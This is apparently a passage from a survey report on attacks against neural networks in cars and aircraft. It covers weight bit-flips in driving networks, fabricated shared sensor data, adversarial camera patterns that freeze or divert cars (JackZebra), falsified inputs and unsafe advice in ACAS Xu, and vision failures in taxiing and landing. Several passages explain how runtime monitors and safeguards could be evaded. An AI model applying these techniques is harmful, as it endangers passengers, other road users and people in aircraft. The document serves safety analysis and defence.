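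The researchers tested two driving systems in a simulator. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a fully autonomous research system with about 21 million weights. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models, and its main network has about 6 million weights. For each run, they flipped two of the 32 bits that store a single weight, then had the system drive along a curved road in good visibility.

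Changing one weight in 21 million can matter because of how computers store weights. The highest exponent bit, one of 32 bits in each weight, is normally 0 when the weight is small. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, and the huge value can dominate the rest of the network's computation. Two bits chosen at random from the 32 include this one 6.25% of the time. A random fault made LBC crash in a similar share of runs, 5.9%, so this bit may explain many of the crashes.

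The researchers also picked weights deliberately, scoring each one by (*g* × *w*)², where *w* is its value and *g* measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in it. They then damaged only the 500 or 50 weights with the highest scores. Hazards in the table are serious lane departures and, for OpenPilot, following another car too closely.

| System | Weights damaged | Hazards | Accidents | Control returned to driver |
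|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | No driver |
| LBC | Top 500 | 12% | 12% | No driver |
| LBC | Top 50 | 14% | 14% | No driver |
| OpenPilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenPilot | Top 500 | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| OpenPilot | Top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Every hazard in LBC ended in an accident, and the hazards typically began one to two seconds into the drive. In one case, only one of the five points marking the car's path through a left turn was wrong, and the car swung wide and hit a wall.

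OpenPilot had far fewer accidents because its safety checks return control to the driver. These simulated results assume that a driver is there to take over, so they do not apply to a driverless taxi. The checks were also poor at detecting danger. Damaging the top 50 weights instead of random ones made hazards almost nine times as common, yet the system handed control back slightly less often.

Schmedding and colleagues also added a safeguard called Ranger to LBC. It records the range of values inside the network during normal driving and clips any value outside that range. Ranger reduced failures on all three types of road they tried and in every kind of weather, but did not eliminate them. Clipping is a natural remedy for enormous values, but it would help less against an attacker who chose small changes that stayed within the normal range.

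Such an attacker would need a copy of the network to score its weights and a way to write to the car's memory. These results therefore matter most where the car's internal barriers protect the brakes but not the network. Common error-correcting memory also offers some protection, because it repairs one flipped bit and detects two, although three can escape it.

### Needless braking

A car brakes needlessly when its software detects something that isn't there or puts a real object in the wrong place. In some of the 21 studies, researchers created false objects by projecting images of people and signs onto roads and walls, and by firing lasers at a lidar. In another, the lidar network mistook a small printed object by the roadside for a vehicle, and the car stopped or changed lanes.

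*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on shared sensor data that shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle rather than adding a fake vehicle. Repeated shifts of up to half a metre produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres. The prediction network then extended the false movement into the future, which put the vehicle's expected path 3 to 5 metres from the true one. The car receiving the data braked because the vehicle beside it seemed about to cut in.

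In the closed-loop tests, the car braked on 9 of 12 clear roads. It lost an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

Such braking most endangers the people in the vehicle behind. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the second avoids a crash only if the gap in seconds is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. Suppose both are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the first makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second vehicle will hit the first at about 38 km/h.

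The simulated braking was much milder than that. The vehicle slowed by 11.7 km/h in one second, a deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared, from only about 22 km/h. The same driver, following one second behind at that speed, would still be about 3 metres from the vehicle ahead when starting to brake. The attack would be more likely to throw a standing bus passenger off balance than to cause a serious crash, unless it worked equally well on faster roads, which the tests did not cover.

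The same attack can also delay necessary braking. When it made a stopped vehicle seem to be out of the way, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact instead of 2.6. These were cases of late braking, not collisions. A car at speed *v* that is *T* seconds from impact needs a deceleration of *v*/(2*T*) to stop in time. With 1.5 seconds left, that is about 2 metres per second squared at 22 km/h, which is gentle, and 5.6 at 60 km/h, which is hard braking.

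Few people could carry out this attack today, because the attacker must be an accepted member of a network of cars that share sensor data. Ordinary security checks on the sender's identity don't stop the attack, because the false positions come from a genuine member. The defence in the same paper compares what different cars report about each important object. It caught every attack in the closed-loop drives, but only 58% to 84% of attacks on recorded drives from a simulated data set, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Even that rate could be a nuisance in a system that checks objects ten times a second, unless earlier filters remove most of the false alarms.

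### Stopped cars and blocked roads

An attacker may be able to stop a car without fooling a neural network. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wan and colleagues on denial-of-service attacks against planners, in which ordinary-looking objects cause a cautious planner to stop the car and keep it stopped.

Suppose a planner lets the car pass an object only if it can leave a fixed margin, and otherwise makes it wait until the object moves. This works well for a pedestrian at the kerb, who will soon cross or walk away. But if the object is a box just inside the margin, the car waits indefinitely because the box never moves. A human driver would see that the box is harmless and edge past. Perception has worked correctly, so a more accurate network would not help. The car needs a rule that ends the wait, such as a time limit after which it tries another path or asks a remote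 operator for help.

Even without an attack, Interfuser finished only 74% of its route in Sahu and colleagues' test drive, because its safety controller made so many unnecessary stops that time ran out. Making the controller less cautious would get the car to its destination more often, but would also remove some of the protection it gave under attack.

Attacks on the network itself can also stop a car. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method of altering camera images, AFM, with five earlier ones. The target was SimLingo, an end-to-end driving network built on a model that processes both images and language. The attacks altered one frame in ten on ten simulated routes.

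| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Average collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

NCF was the most effective attack when measured by how little of the route the car completed, because the car never left its starting point. Zeng and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading. They call the result "static freezing" and rank it below "active hijacking", in which the car keeps moving and leaves the road or its route. They are clearly right that a car that never sets off cannot run anyone over.

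The rest of the ranking is less certain. It favours AFM, which made the car leave the road most often, but two much older methods caused more collisions. DiffAttack, which Zeng and colleagues class mainly as an attack that freezes the car, averaged 0.6 collisions in the 5% of the route that the car completed. That is a higher rate per kilometre than AFM's, although it is based on only about six collisions. AFM also left the car stuck on 60% of routes, so the two categories overlap considerably. AFM's strongest advantage is that its changes to the images would be hard for people to see. Zeng and colleagues made all the changes digitally and have not yet tested the method on a physical road.

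The severity of a stop also depends on where the car is. NCF's car froze before it entered traffic, which is about the safest place to stop. A driver who meets a stationary car on a 30 km/h street needs about 17 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 110 km/h the driver needs about 112 metres, which can be more than the visible distance on a bend or over the crest of a hill. The people in both cars could die, so a freeze in a fast lane belongs in the highest severity class, S3. A car that stops on a railway crossing, in a tunnel with a fire or in front of an ambulance can also lead to deaths, even if no other car hits it at speed. Passengers may also be in danger if the attacker stopped the car to reach them.

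Sahu and colleagues suggest a common defence, in which a car could begin a safe halt when a detector notices that someone has tampered with its camera images. Their detector made no mistakes on its test images, which came from the same three kinds of attack as its training images. But if every alarm stops the car, an attacker who wants to block a road only has to set off the alarm, and a crude attack would be enough. A safe halt is therefore an improvement only if the car can first move out of the way of traffic.

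### Diverted trips

The attacks described above cause visible failures. Sun and colleagues looked for a failure that passengers might not notice, in which the car drives normally but to the wrong place. Their system, JackZebra, uses a vehicle that travels about 12 metres ahead of the victim and carries a screen on its back, like a mobile advertisement. Patterns on the screen bias the victim's network towards steering left, right or straight on. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's response, and the system changes the pattern if the car drifts from the attacker's route.

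The important difference between JackZebra and a sticker is that JackZebra constantly corrects the car's course, so it can recover from many small errors, much as a driver does with a steering wheel. A sticker's fixed pattern has to work the first time, from whatever angle the car approaches. The victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only about three quarters of JackZebra's pattern changes, but this was enough to control most trips.

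The researchers chose 13 ordinary routes in a driving simulator and gave each three false destinations, one, two or three junctions away. At every junction, the attacker's route differed from the car's planned route. A diversion counted as successful if the car came within 6 metres of the false destination in 10 minutes. Against SimLingo, 34 of the 39 diversions succeeded, as did the same number against TCP, a smaller end-to-end network.

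The attack on SimLingo succeeded on 12 of 13 trips with one junction and 10 of 13 with three. This roughly fits an independent 92% chance of success at each junction, since 0.92³ is about 78%. At that rate, the attack would succeed on a little under half of trips with ten junctions. The numbers are too small for a precise forecast, but diverting a car across a city is probably much harder than these success rates suggest.

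Some trips failed for reasons that had little to do with the attack, such as simulator crashes. In other failed trips, traffic lights separated the two vehicles, or the road was too narrow for them to keep formation. In a separate test on one route, JackZebra worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the other three, and in the last a low sun reflected off the back of the lead vehicle and changed the colours.

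The victim car mostly obeyed the law. It ran none of the seven red lights it met, because the lead vehicle stopped at them and switched off its screen. It broke the rule at two of five stop signs, where it stopped behind the lead vehicle but did not stop again at the line. It also braked hard less often than an unattacked car on the same routes. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that passengers would not notice the attack. But they measured only the car's movement, and a passenger who knows the city or looks at a map would have other clues.

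One existing defence, which smooths suspicious areas of the camera image, cut successful diversions of TCP from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. The defence helped less than these figures suggest, because four of the five cars that missed the attacker's destination still covered 98% or 99% of the route to it.

The attack also depends on knowledge of the victim's network. Sun and colleagues tested patterns designed for one version of TCP against two others, on four routes, and the cars followed between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route. This is good evidence that an update would not stop the attack. But the versions are closely related, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would affect a network that a company has developed in secret.

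The physical test was much more limited than the simulation. The researchers used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. They programmed the victim car to drive straight ahead, and the patterns on the phone turned its wheels by an average of about 20 degrees to the left and 13 degrees to the right. This shows that a screen can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but the test could not show that a screen can override a destination, because the model car had none.

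JackZebra would be much less of a threat to commercial robotaxis if their software compared each car's position, taken from satellites and its map, with its planned route. The software can then alert the operator when a car turns the wrong way at two junctions in a row, even if the driving looks normal. Sun and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, which compare camera data with the map, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

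The severity scales described earlier do not suit diverted trips. ISO 26262 grades injuries from a malfunction, but a safe drive to the wrong address injures nobody. The harm comes afterwards, when people waiting there might rob or kidnap the passenger or steal valuable cargo. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for deliberate attacks, fits somewhat better because it also rates financial, operational and privacy damage, but a kidnapping after a safe drive is still hard to classify.

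### The European scenarios of 2021

According to Dede and colleagues, typical attacks on a car's AI include paint on the road that misleads its navigation and stickers that stop it recognising a stop sign. They also ran two experiments on a traffic-sign network. In one, described earlier, the network misread a "keep right" sign as "priority road". In the other, they added faint noise to an image of two signs, and the network detected more than 100 signs.

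The paint example is the best supported. In several of the 21 studies, marks on the road caused lane departures, and stickers did so with a real Tesla. Hiding a stop sign from a car has proved harder than it seemed in 2021, at least when the attacker does not know the car's neural network.

Dede and colleagues did not connect their sign network to a vehicle, so the outcomes of the two experiments can only be inferred. A car that reads "priority road" might enter a junction without giving way, and a side impact there could kill someone. The closest test among the 21 studies used a laser to change the colour that a camera recorded for a traffic light. The hundred false signs could cause needless braking if the car treated any of them as real. SlowTrack suggests a worse possibility, in which the car rejects them all but takes so long to process them that it brakes too late for a real hazard.

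JackZebra matches none of these four cases, because every sign and lane marking along the diverted route was genuine.

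## Wrong turn advice in aircraft collision avoidance

When two aircraft come too close, a collision avoidance system has to choose a manoeuvre, and a wrong choice can be worse than none.

Collision avoidance is the last protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the two generations that regulators have accepted. TCAS, which airliners must carry, follows hand-written rules and tells pilots to climb or descend. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best manoeuvre in a large table of numbers. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also tell the remote pilot to turn, because many of these aircraft climb and descend too slowly to rely on vertical manoeuvres.

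### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu chooses its turn commands from seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The seventh is the previous command, which helps keep the advice consistent.

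There are five possible commands. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. The others are weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second, each to the left or right.

Engineers calculated the table in advance by working backwards from collisions. For every combination of inputs, they scored each command by its likely consequences, with a heavy penalty for a collision and small ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier command. In flight, the system picks the command with the best score.

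The table was too big for certified flight computers. Even after engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older hardware required a table smaller than about 120 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes.

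The best and second-best commands often have nearly the same score, so a small error in the network can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they would change the command. This raised the network's agreement with the table on turn commands from 72–74% to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smoothed out the jumps between table entries.

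The version most researchers study uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous commands and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons and takes the other five inputs. These networks compress the table from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, but the system regulators accepted still uses a table, so a flaw in the networks does not affect aircraft now flying.

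Researchers have long used the 45 networks to test software that proves facts about neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still included 186 problems based on them. These problems concern single decisions, such as whether the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Even if every such decision were right, proving that the aircraft is safe would require a closed-loop analysis.

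### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks in a closed loop with the aircraft's motion. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each command instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. These conditions are easier than real ones, and a failure under them can't be attributed to sensor noise, a slow pilot or an evasive intruder.

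The researchers started from every possible near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous command. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks on those positions to check whether they would have issued the command that led to the near collision. They repeated this step until the networks' commands could not have led there from any earlier position, which made the group safe, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is inactive.

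Bak and Tran kept the number of positions finite by rounding the inputs to a grid, which they call quantisation. Whenever the quantised system failed, they replayed the encounter on the original networks with exact inputs. They usually found a genuine near-collision in less than a minute.

In the most troubling case, the aircraft using the system flew at 114 feet per second (68 knots), and an intruder approached from behind at the same height at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots). The slower aircraft was already to one side of the intruder's path and moving away from it, but the network turned it back toward that path.

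| Seconds from start | Distance apart | Turned so far | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 ft | 0° | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 ft | 0° | Weak right |
| 30 | 31,859 ft | 34.5° | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 ft | 70.5° | Strong right |
| 58 | 3,418 ft | 82.5° | Weak right |
| 61 | 254 ft | 88.5° | Strong right |

If the aircraft had kept flying straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,260 feet to its right, more than eight times the near-collision distance, according to a calculation from the published starting positions and speeds. Bak and Tran checked the distance only once per second, so the two aircraft came closer than the last distance in the table. Continuing the same motion for another fifth of a second brings them within about 110 feet of each other, roughly the wingspan of a Boeing 737.

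The intruder's speed is a weakness of this example. The networks were trained on speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, but the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). However, Bak and Tran also found a near-collision at ordinary speeds, with the aircraft at 66 knots and the intruder at 231 knots. These aircraft were on a collision course from the start, so the network failed to prevent the danger but did not create it. A few seconds before the end, its command jumped from weak left to strong right as the measured direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

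Such failures rarely happen by chance. In 1.5 million random encounters at the same height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions, or about one in 88,000. Even in 150 million random encounters, none of the near-collisions involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second (about 549 knots), so random testing would have missed the one at 231 knots. An attacker could instead look for such failures with the same kind of backward search.

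Bak and Tran proved the quantised version safe under tighter limits, with the system's own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another near-collision in the original networks. The proof has little practical value because nearly all of the speed range they proved safe is above the standard's 600-knot limit, and most large drones fly far slower.

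They did not report running the original table on the same encounters, so some of the bad advice may come from the table itself. A remedy that falls back on the table could then repeat that advice.

### Falsified sensor readings

An attacker might exploit these weaknesses by falsifying the network's inputs. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for the smallest changes to chosen inputs that produce a wrong command. The program expresses the network as a set of equations and inequalities, adds the condition that the wrong command gets the best score, and passes the problem to a standard optimisation solver.

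| Inputs changed | Attempts | Wrong command obtained | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 hours |

Just under a quarter of the attempts on ACAS Xu worked. When Kashyap and colleagues also specified which command should come second, 2 of 16 attempts worked, and when they specified the full ranking of all five commands, none did. However, the aircraft follows only the top command, so an attacker would need the full ranking only to evade a monitor that checked for odd scores.

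The low success rate with five inputs is probably an artefact. An attacker who can change five inputs can always leave one alone, so the true rate should be at least as high as with four. The researchers report that their program often ran out of time on the larger problems.

Other details make the results look less worrying. Except in the last row, the number of attempts is four times the number of input combinations, which suggests that the researchers tried four wrong commands with every combination in a single encounter. The success rate may therefore not apply to other encounters. The researchers also limited each change to 5, apparently whatever the unit. If the inputs were in feet and radians, as in Bak and Tran's study, 5 feet is a trivial change to a distance, but 5 radians is most of a full circle. The search also takes longer than the encounter, so an attacker would have to prepare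 the false readings in advance.

Kashyap and colleagues tested single decisions and did not simulate a flight. One second of a mistaken weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees. At 68 knots, that would move the aircraft only about 160 feet sideways over the next 54 seconds, even if nothing corrected it. To cause a collision, an attacker would have to keep the false readings consistent for much longer, or use them to make an encounter look like one in which the network keeps advising turns the wrong way. None of these studies demonstrated such an attack from start to finish.

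False readings are also hard to get into the system. Aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, but a collision avoidance system must check a broadcast by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder before using it, as Katz and colleagues explain. Software then combines readings over time into a track, much as a car does. The *ReLUSyn* attacks bypassed these steps because the researchers changed the numbers at the network's input. They also assumed that the attacker could read the network's weights, which they admit would be difficult for a safety-critical system.

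False readings that did get through might need only small errors to be dangerous. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied HorizontalCAS, an open-source simplification of ACAS Xu. With exact sensors, fixed speeds and tight limits on how the aircraft could turn, they proved that its networks kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. With position errors of up to 5%, they could no longer prove the system safe. In many positions the networks could command either a strong left or a strong right turn, and might alternate between them until the aircraft nearly collided. The method overestimates where the aircraft could go, so the failed proof is weaker evidence of danger than a counterexample would be.

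### Are the errors only borderline?

In 2017, researchers showed adversarial cases to experts on ACAS Xu, who were not alarmed. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct commands into clusters of similar encounters that shared a command. A network that gives a different command inside a dense cluster has probably made a mistake.

Researchers checked the 40 densest clusters for one of the ACAS Xu networks, using a program that either proves a command correct throughout a cluster or produces a counterexample. The program proved 18 clusters safe and found wrong commands in 6, while most of the others reached the 12-hour time limit. The networks' developers advised counting only errors that had the same headings and speeds as nearby correct examples, which left 4 clusters with errors. The experts agreed that these errors were real, but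 called them "small-range or border cases" and did not consider them crucial.

Near the border between two commands, both have almost the same score, so the second-best is only slightly worse. If an intruding aircraft is straight ahead, for example, a left turn and a right turn may work equally well.

But that reasoning depends on the system continuing to advise the same turn. In some of the *DeepSafe* errors, the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right, and an aircraft that alternates between the two stays roughly on course for the collision. The study also covered only the densest clusters of training examples for one network, where errors were least likely. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied a stricter test by checking whether each command was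 safe given how the aircraft could move. They found thousands of unsafe commands in a network built for research.

The experts' description does not fit Bak and Tran's main counterexample, published five years after *DeepSafe*. In it, the network kept the aircraft turning right for 54 seconds while the distance between the two aircraft shrank from 54,540 feet to 254. The experts may well have been right about the cases they saw.

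### Falling back on the original table

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes disagree with the table and add a safety net to correct it. They run the finished network on every point of the table's grid and store the table's answer wherever the network gives a different one. In flight, the system first checks whether the current situation is among these stored exceptions. If it is, the system uses the stored answer. Otherwise, it runs the network.

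Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and for VerticalCAS, a similar simplification of the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points where the network agreed with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

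Both would fit on current flight computers, and both answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. A poor network would be as correct as a good one, but it would need a longer list of exceptions. Certification is much easier because engineers test every case on the grid and no longer have to argue that the network will probably work on cases they did not test.

The safety net is guaranteed only to agree with the table, so it will reproduce any bad advice the table gives. The guarantee also applies only to grid points, and the system rounds everything in between to the nearest one. In HorizontalCAS, grid points are 9 degrees apart in angle and, at long range, up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. Christensen and colleagues mention an earlier safety net, from 2021, that avoided this problem by checking whole regions between grid points, but it covered only aircraft at the same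 height and one pair of speeds.

HorizontalCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, so it cannot represent any of Bak and Tran's counterexamples. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full ACAS Xu standard would take roughly 10,000 times as many grid points per network. They present their work as a demonstration of the method and do not claim that a full-size version would fit on current hardware.

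A safety net offers only partial protection against an attacker. Because the system rounds its inputs, a tiny change that stays within the same grid cell has no effect, which rules out many of the attacks that *ReLUSyn* searches for. A larger falsification still works, because the system looks up the advice for a situation the aircraft is not in. The list of exceptions also fits only the network that engineers tested. If an attacker alters the weights, as in the earlier experiments on driving networks, new errors can appear at points not on the list. The aircraft would therefore also have to check that nobody had changed the network.

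### With people aboard

ACAS Xu runs on uncrewed aircraft, but the aircraft they need to avoid may be an airliner. A collision with a large drone at more than 600 knots, the closing speed in Bak and Tran's example, would probably destroy both aircraft, an outcome classed as catastrophic in aviation. If airliners used a similar network for climb and descent advice, a collision could involve hundreds of people aboard each aircraft.

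The remote pilot would have had time to prevent the near-collision in that example. According to the published positions, stopping the turn at any point in its first half-minute would have kept the aircraft more than 500 feet apart, and TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond. Even after that half-minute, a modest climb or descent would probably have been enough. The full ACAS Xu can recommend one, although the 45 networks cannot.

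The mistake is much harder to recognise than to correct, because the intruder came from behind and a remote pilot has no window. A gentle, steady turn also looks like ordinary avoidance. Pilots learn to follow these commands promptly because there is usually no time to check whether they are right.

When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a three-second response delay in VerticalCAS, they could no longer rule out near-collisions. The network might advise a descent, then reverse its advice because the aircraft was still climbing on an earlier command, and keep reversing it. Preventing repeated reversals solved the problem in their analysis.

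An air traffic controller can see both aircraft on radar and might notice one turning into the other's path. A controller who relied on a learned tool for resolving conflicts would be a less independent check. But international rules tell pilots to follow the collision avoidance system, TCAS, when it contradicts the controller. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed why. One crew obeyed the controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, the other crew descended as their own TCAS advised, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The rule saves lives as long as the system is right more often than the controller. If someone exploited a flaw in the system, the same rule would make the crew less likely to listen to a controller who had seen the danger.

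The other aircraft may still get out of the way. Bak and Tran's intruder never reacts, whereas an airliner's TCAS would normally advise its crew to climb or descend. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and their pilots respond. Losing one of two working systems would therefore raise the risk about eightfold, and harmful advice could raise it further.

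## Errors in taxiing, landing and flight stabilisation

The harm from a wrong output depends on how much time and height the aircraft has left to correct it. A taxiing aircraft has no height to lose and can stop within a few metres. An airliner three nautical miles from the runway is about 290 metres up and about 77 seconds from landing. A small drone that loses its lift at 120 metres hits the ground in about 5 seconds.

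### Taxiing

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for a US defence research programme. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead, and a neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple hand-written controller then steers to bring both values to zero.

The controller has no other information about the runway, so it steers towards wherever the network places the centreline. If the network's estimate is off by a constant 3 metres, the aircraft settles 3 metres from the true centreline while the controller receives an estimate of zero deviation.

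In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran TaxiNet in a closed loop in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the researchers started it up to 8 metres away and up to 30 degrees off course, they allowed it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The aircraft did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, which showed that the network had caused all the failures.

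No attacker took part in these tests, and the errors had ordinary causes. The aircraft veered completely off the test runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses it and hides the centreline and edge markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera's view and made the steering erratic. Switching off shadows in the simulator fixed this. Retraining the network on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions cut the share of runs in which the aircraft left the runway to 0.6%, but the network still failed at the crossing.

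A later study, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), found a failure that looks more like an attack. It calculated which of about a million combinations of position and heading would end with TaxiNet steering a simulated Cessna off the runway. From some positions, the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it, past the limit of 10 metres from the centre.

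When the researchers covered the strip in the images with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on the runway at night, when the strip was too dark for the network to pick out. Random testing needed 145 simulated runs on average to find one such failure.

An attacker might achieve the same effect by painting a false line, much as three stickers once caused a Tesla to steer towards the oncoming lane. But in early tests, the tyre marks that Fremont and colleagues added in various places on the runway had a negligible effect.

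In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a smaller network for the same task, using one image per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre after 20 seconds. The researchers then deliberately disturbed every image, using a search program that could change each pixel only by a limited amount.

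| Largest change to a pixel (share of the black-to-white range) | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.7% | Aircraft stayed on |
| 2.8% | Aircraft left after 26 seconds |
| 3.5% | Aircraft left after 21 seconds |
| 4.0% | Aircraft left after 11 seconds |

With disturbances of 3.5%, pushing the aircraft steadily to the left was not enough. The program instead turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, and the swing carried it off. Random disturbances of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre, even when the researchers used the most disruptive of 5,000 for each image.

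The attack worked only when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, and the same strategy failed from other starting points. The researchers altered the images after the camera had taken them, so a real attacker would need access to the aircraft's computer or a way to produce the same changes on the ground.

An attentive pilot could prevent all these accidents. At the 5 metres per second used in the two Cessna studies, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres. If nobody intervened, the aircraft would probably damage its landing gear and get stuck in the grass. The danger is much greater if it strays into the path of another aircraft that is taking off or landing. The 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife, which was not caused by software, killed 583 people.

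### Landing

Airliners now land with two pilots, radio beams from the ground and satellite navigation. A vision-based landing system could add to these aids or replace some of them. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) describes the usual design. One network finds the runway in the camera image and crops the image around it. A second network locates features such as the runway's four corners in the crop. The system then uses conventional geometry to calculate where the aircraft must be for those features to appear where they do.

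An error in the first stage affects everything after it. If the crop cuts off part of the runway and leaves fewer than three corners, the estimated position becomes unreliable. Zouzou and colleagues therefore enlarge the crop by a margin calculated from the network's past errors, so that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability. This guarantee depends on new images resembling those used to set the margin, and an attacker can make them differ.

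Errors in the second stage can be easier to catch when they are inconsistent with each other. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, give an example in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. This would make a 2,000-metre runway look about 9% too short. Its length alone would then suggest that the runway is about 10% farther away than it is, and the aircraft about 10% higher. But the near end still has the right width for the true distance, so no single aircraft position fits all four corners.

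Their monitor checks for this kind of contradiction with a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. It finds the position that best fits the four corners and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It then compares these points with the network's predictions, giving less weight to the less certain ones. If the total mismatch is too large, it rejects the estimate. When the researchers moved the far end by 184 metres in their test images, the mismatch was clearly larger than in normal cases.

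The monitor can miss an error that moves all the corners together. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less effective as the errors at different corners become more alike, and cannot detect a fault when those errors match perfectly. An attacker would have good reason to aim for such an error.

If the whole runway appeared 184 metres closer than it was, with its corners in consistent positions, an aircraft on a normal 3-degree descent would fly about 10 metres too low (184 × tan 3°) all the way down. Airliners usually cross the start of the runway at a height of about 15 metres, so this one would cross it at 5 to 6 metres. It may still land safely, but an error of 300 metres would bring the aircraft down before the runway.

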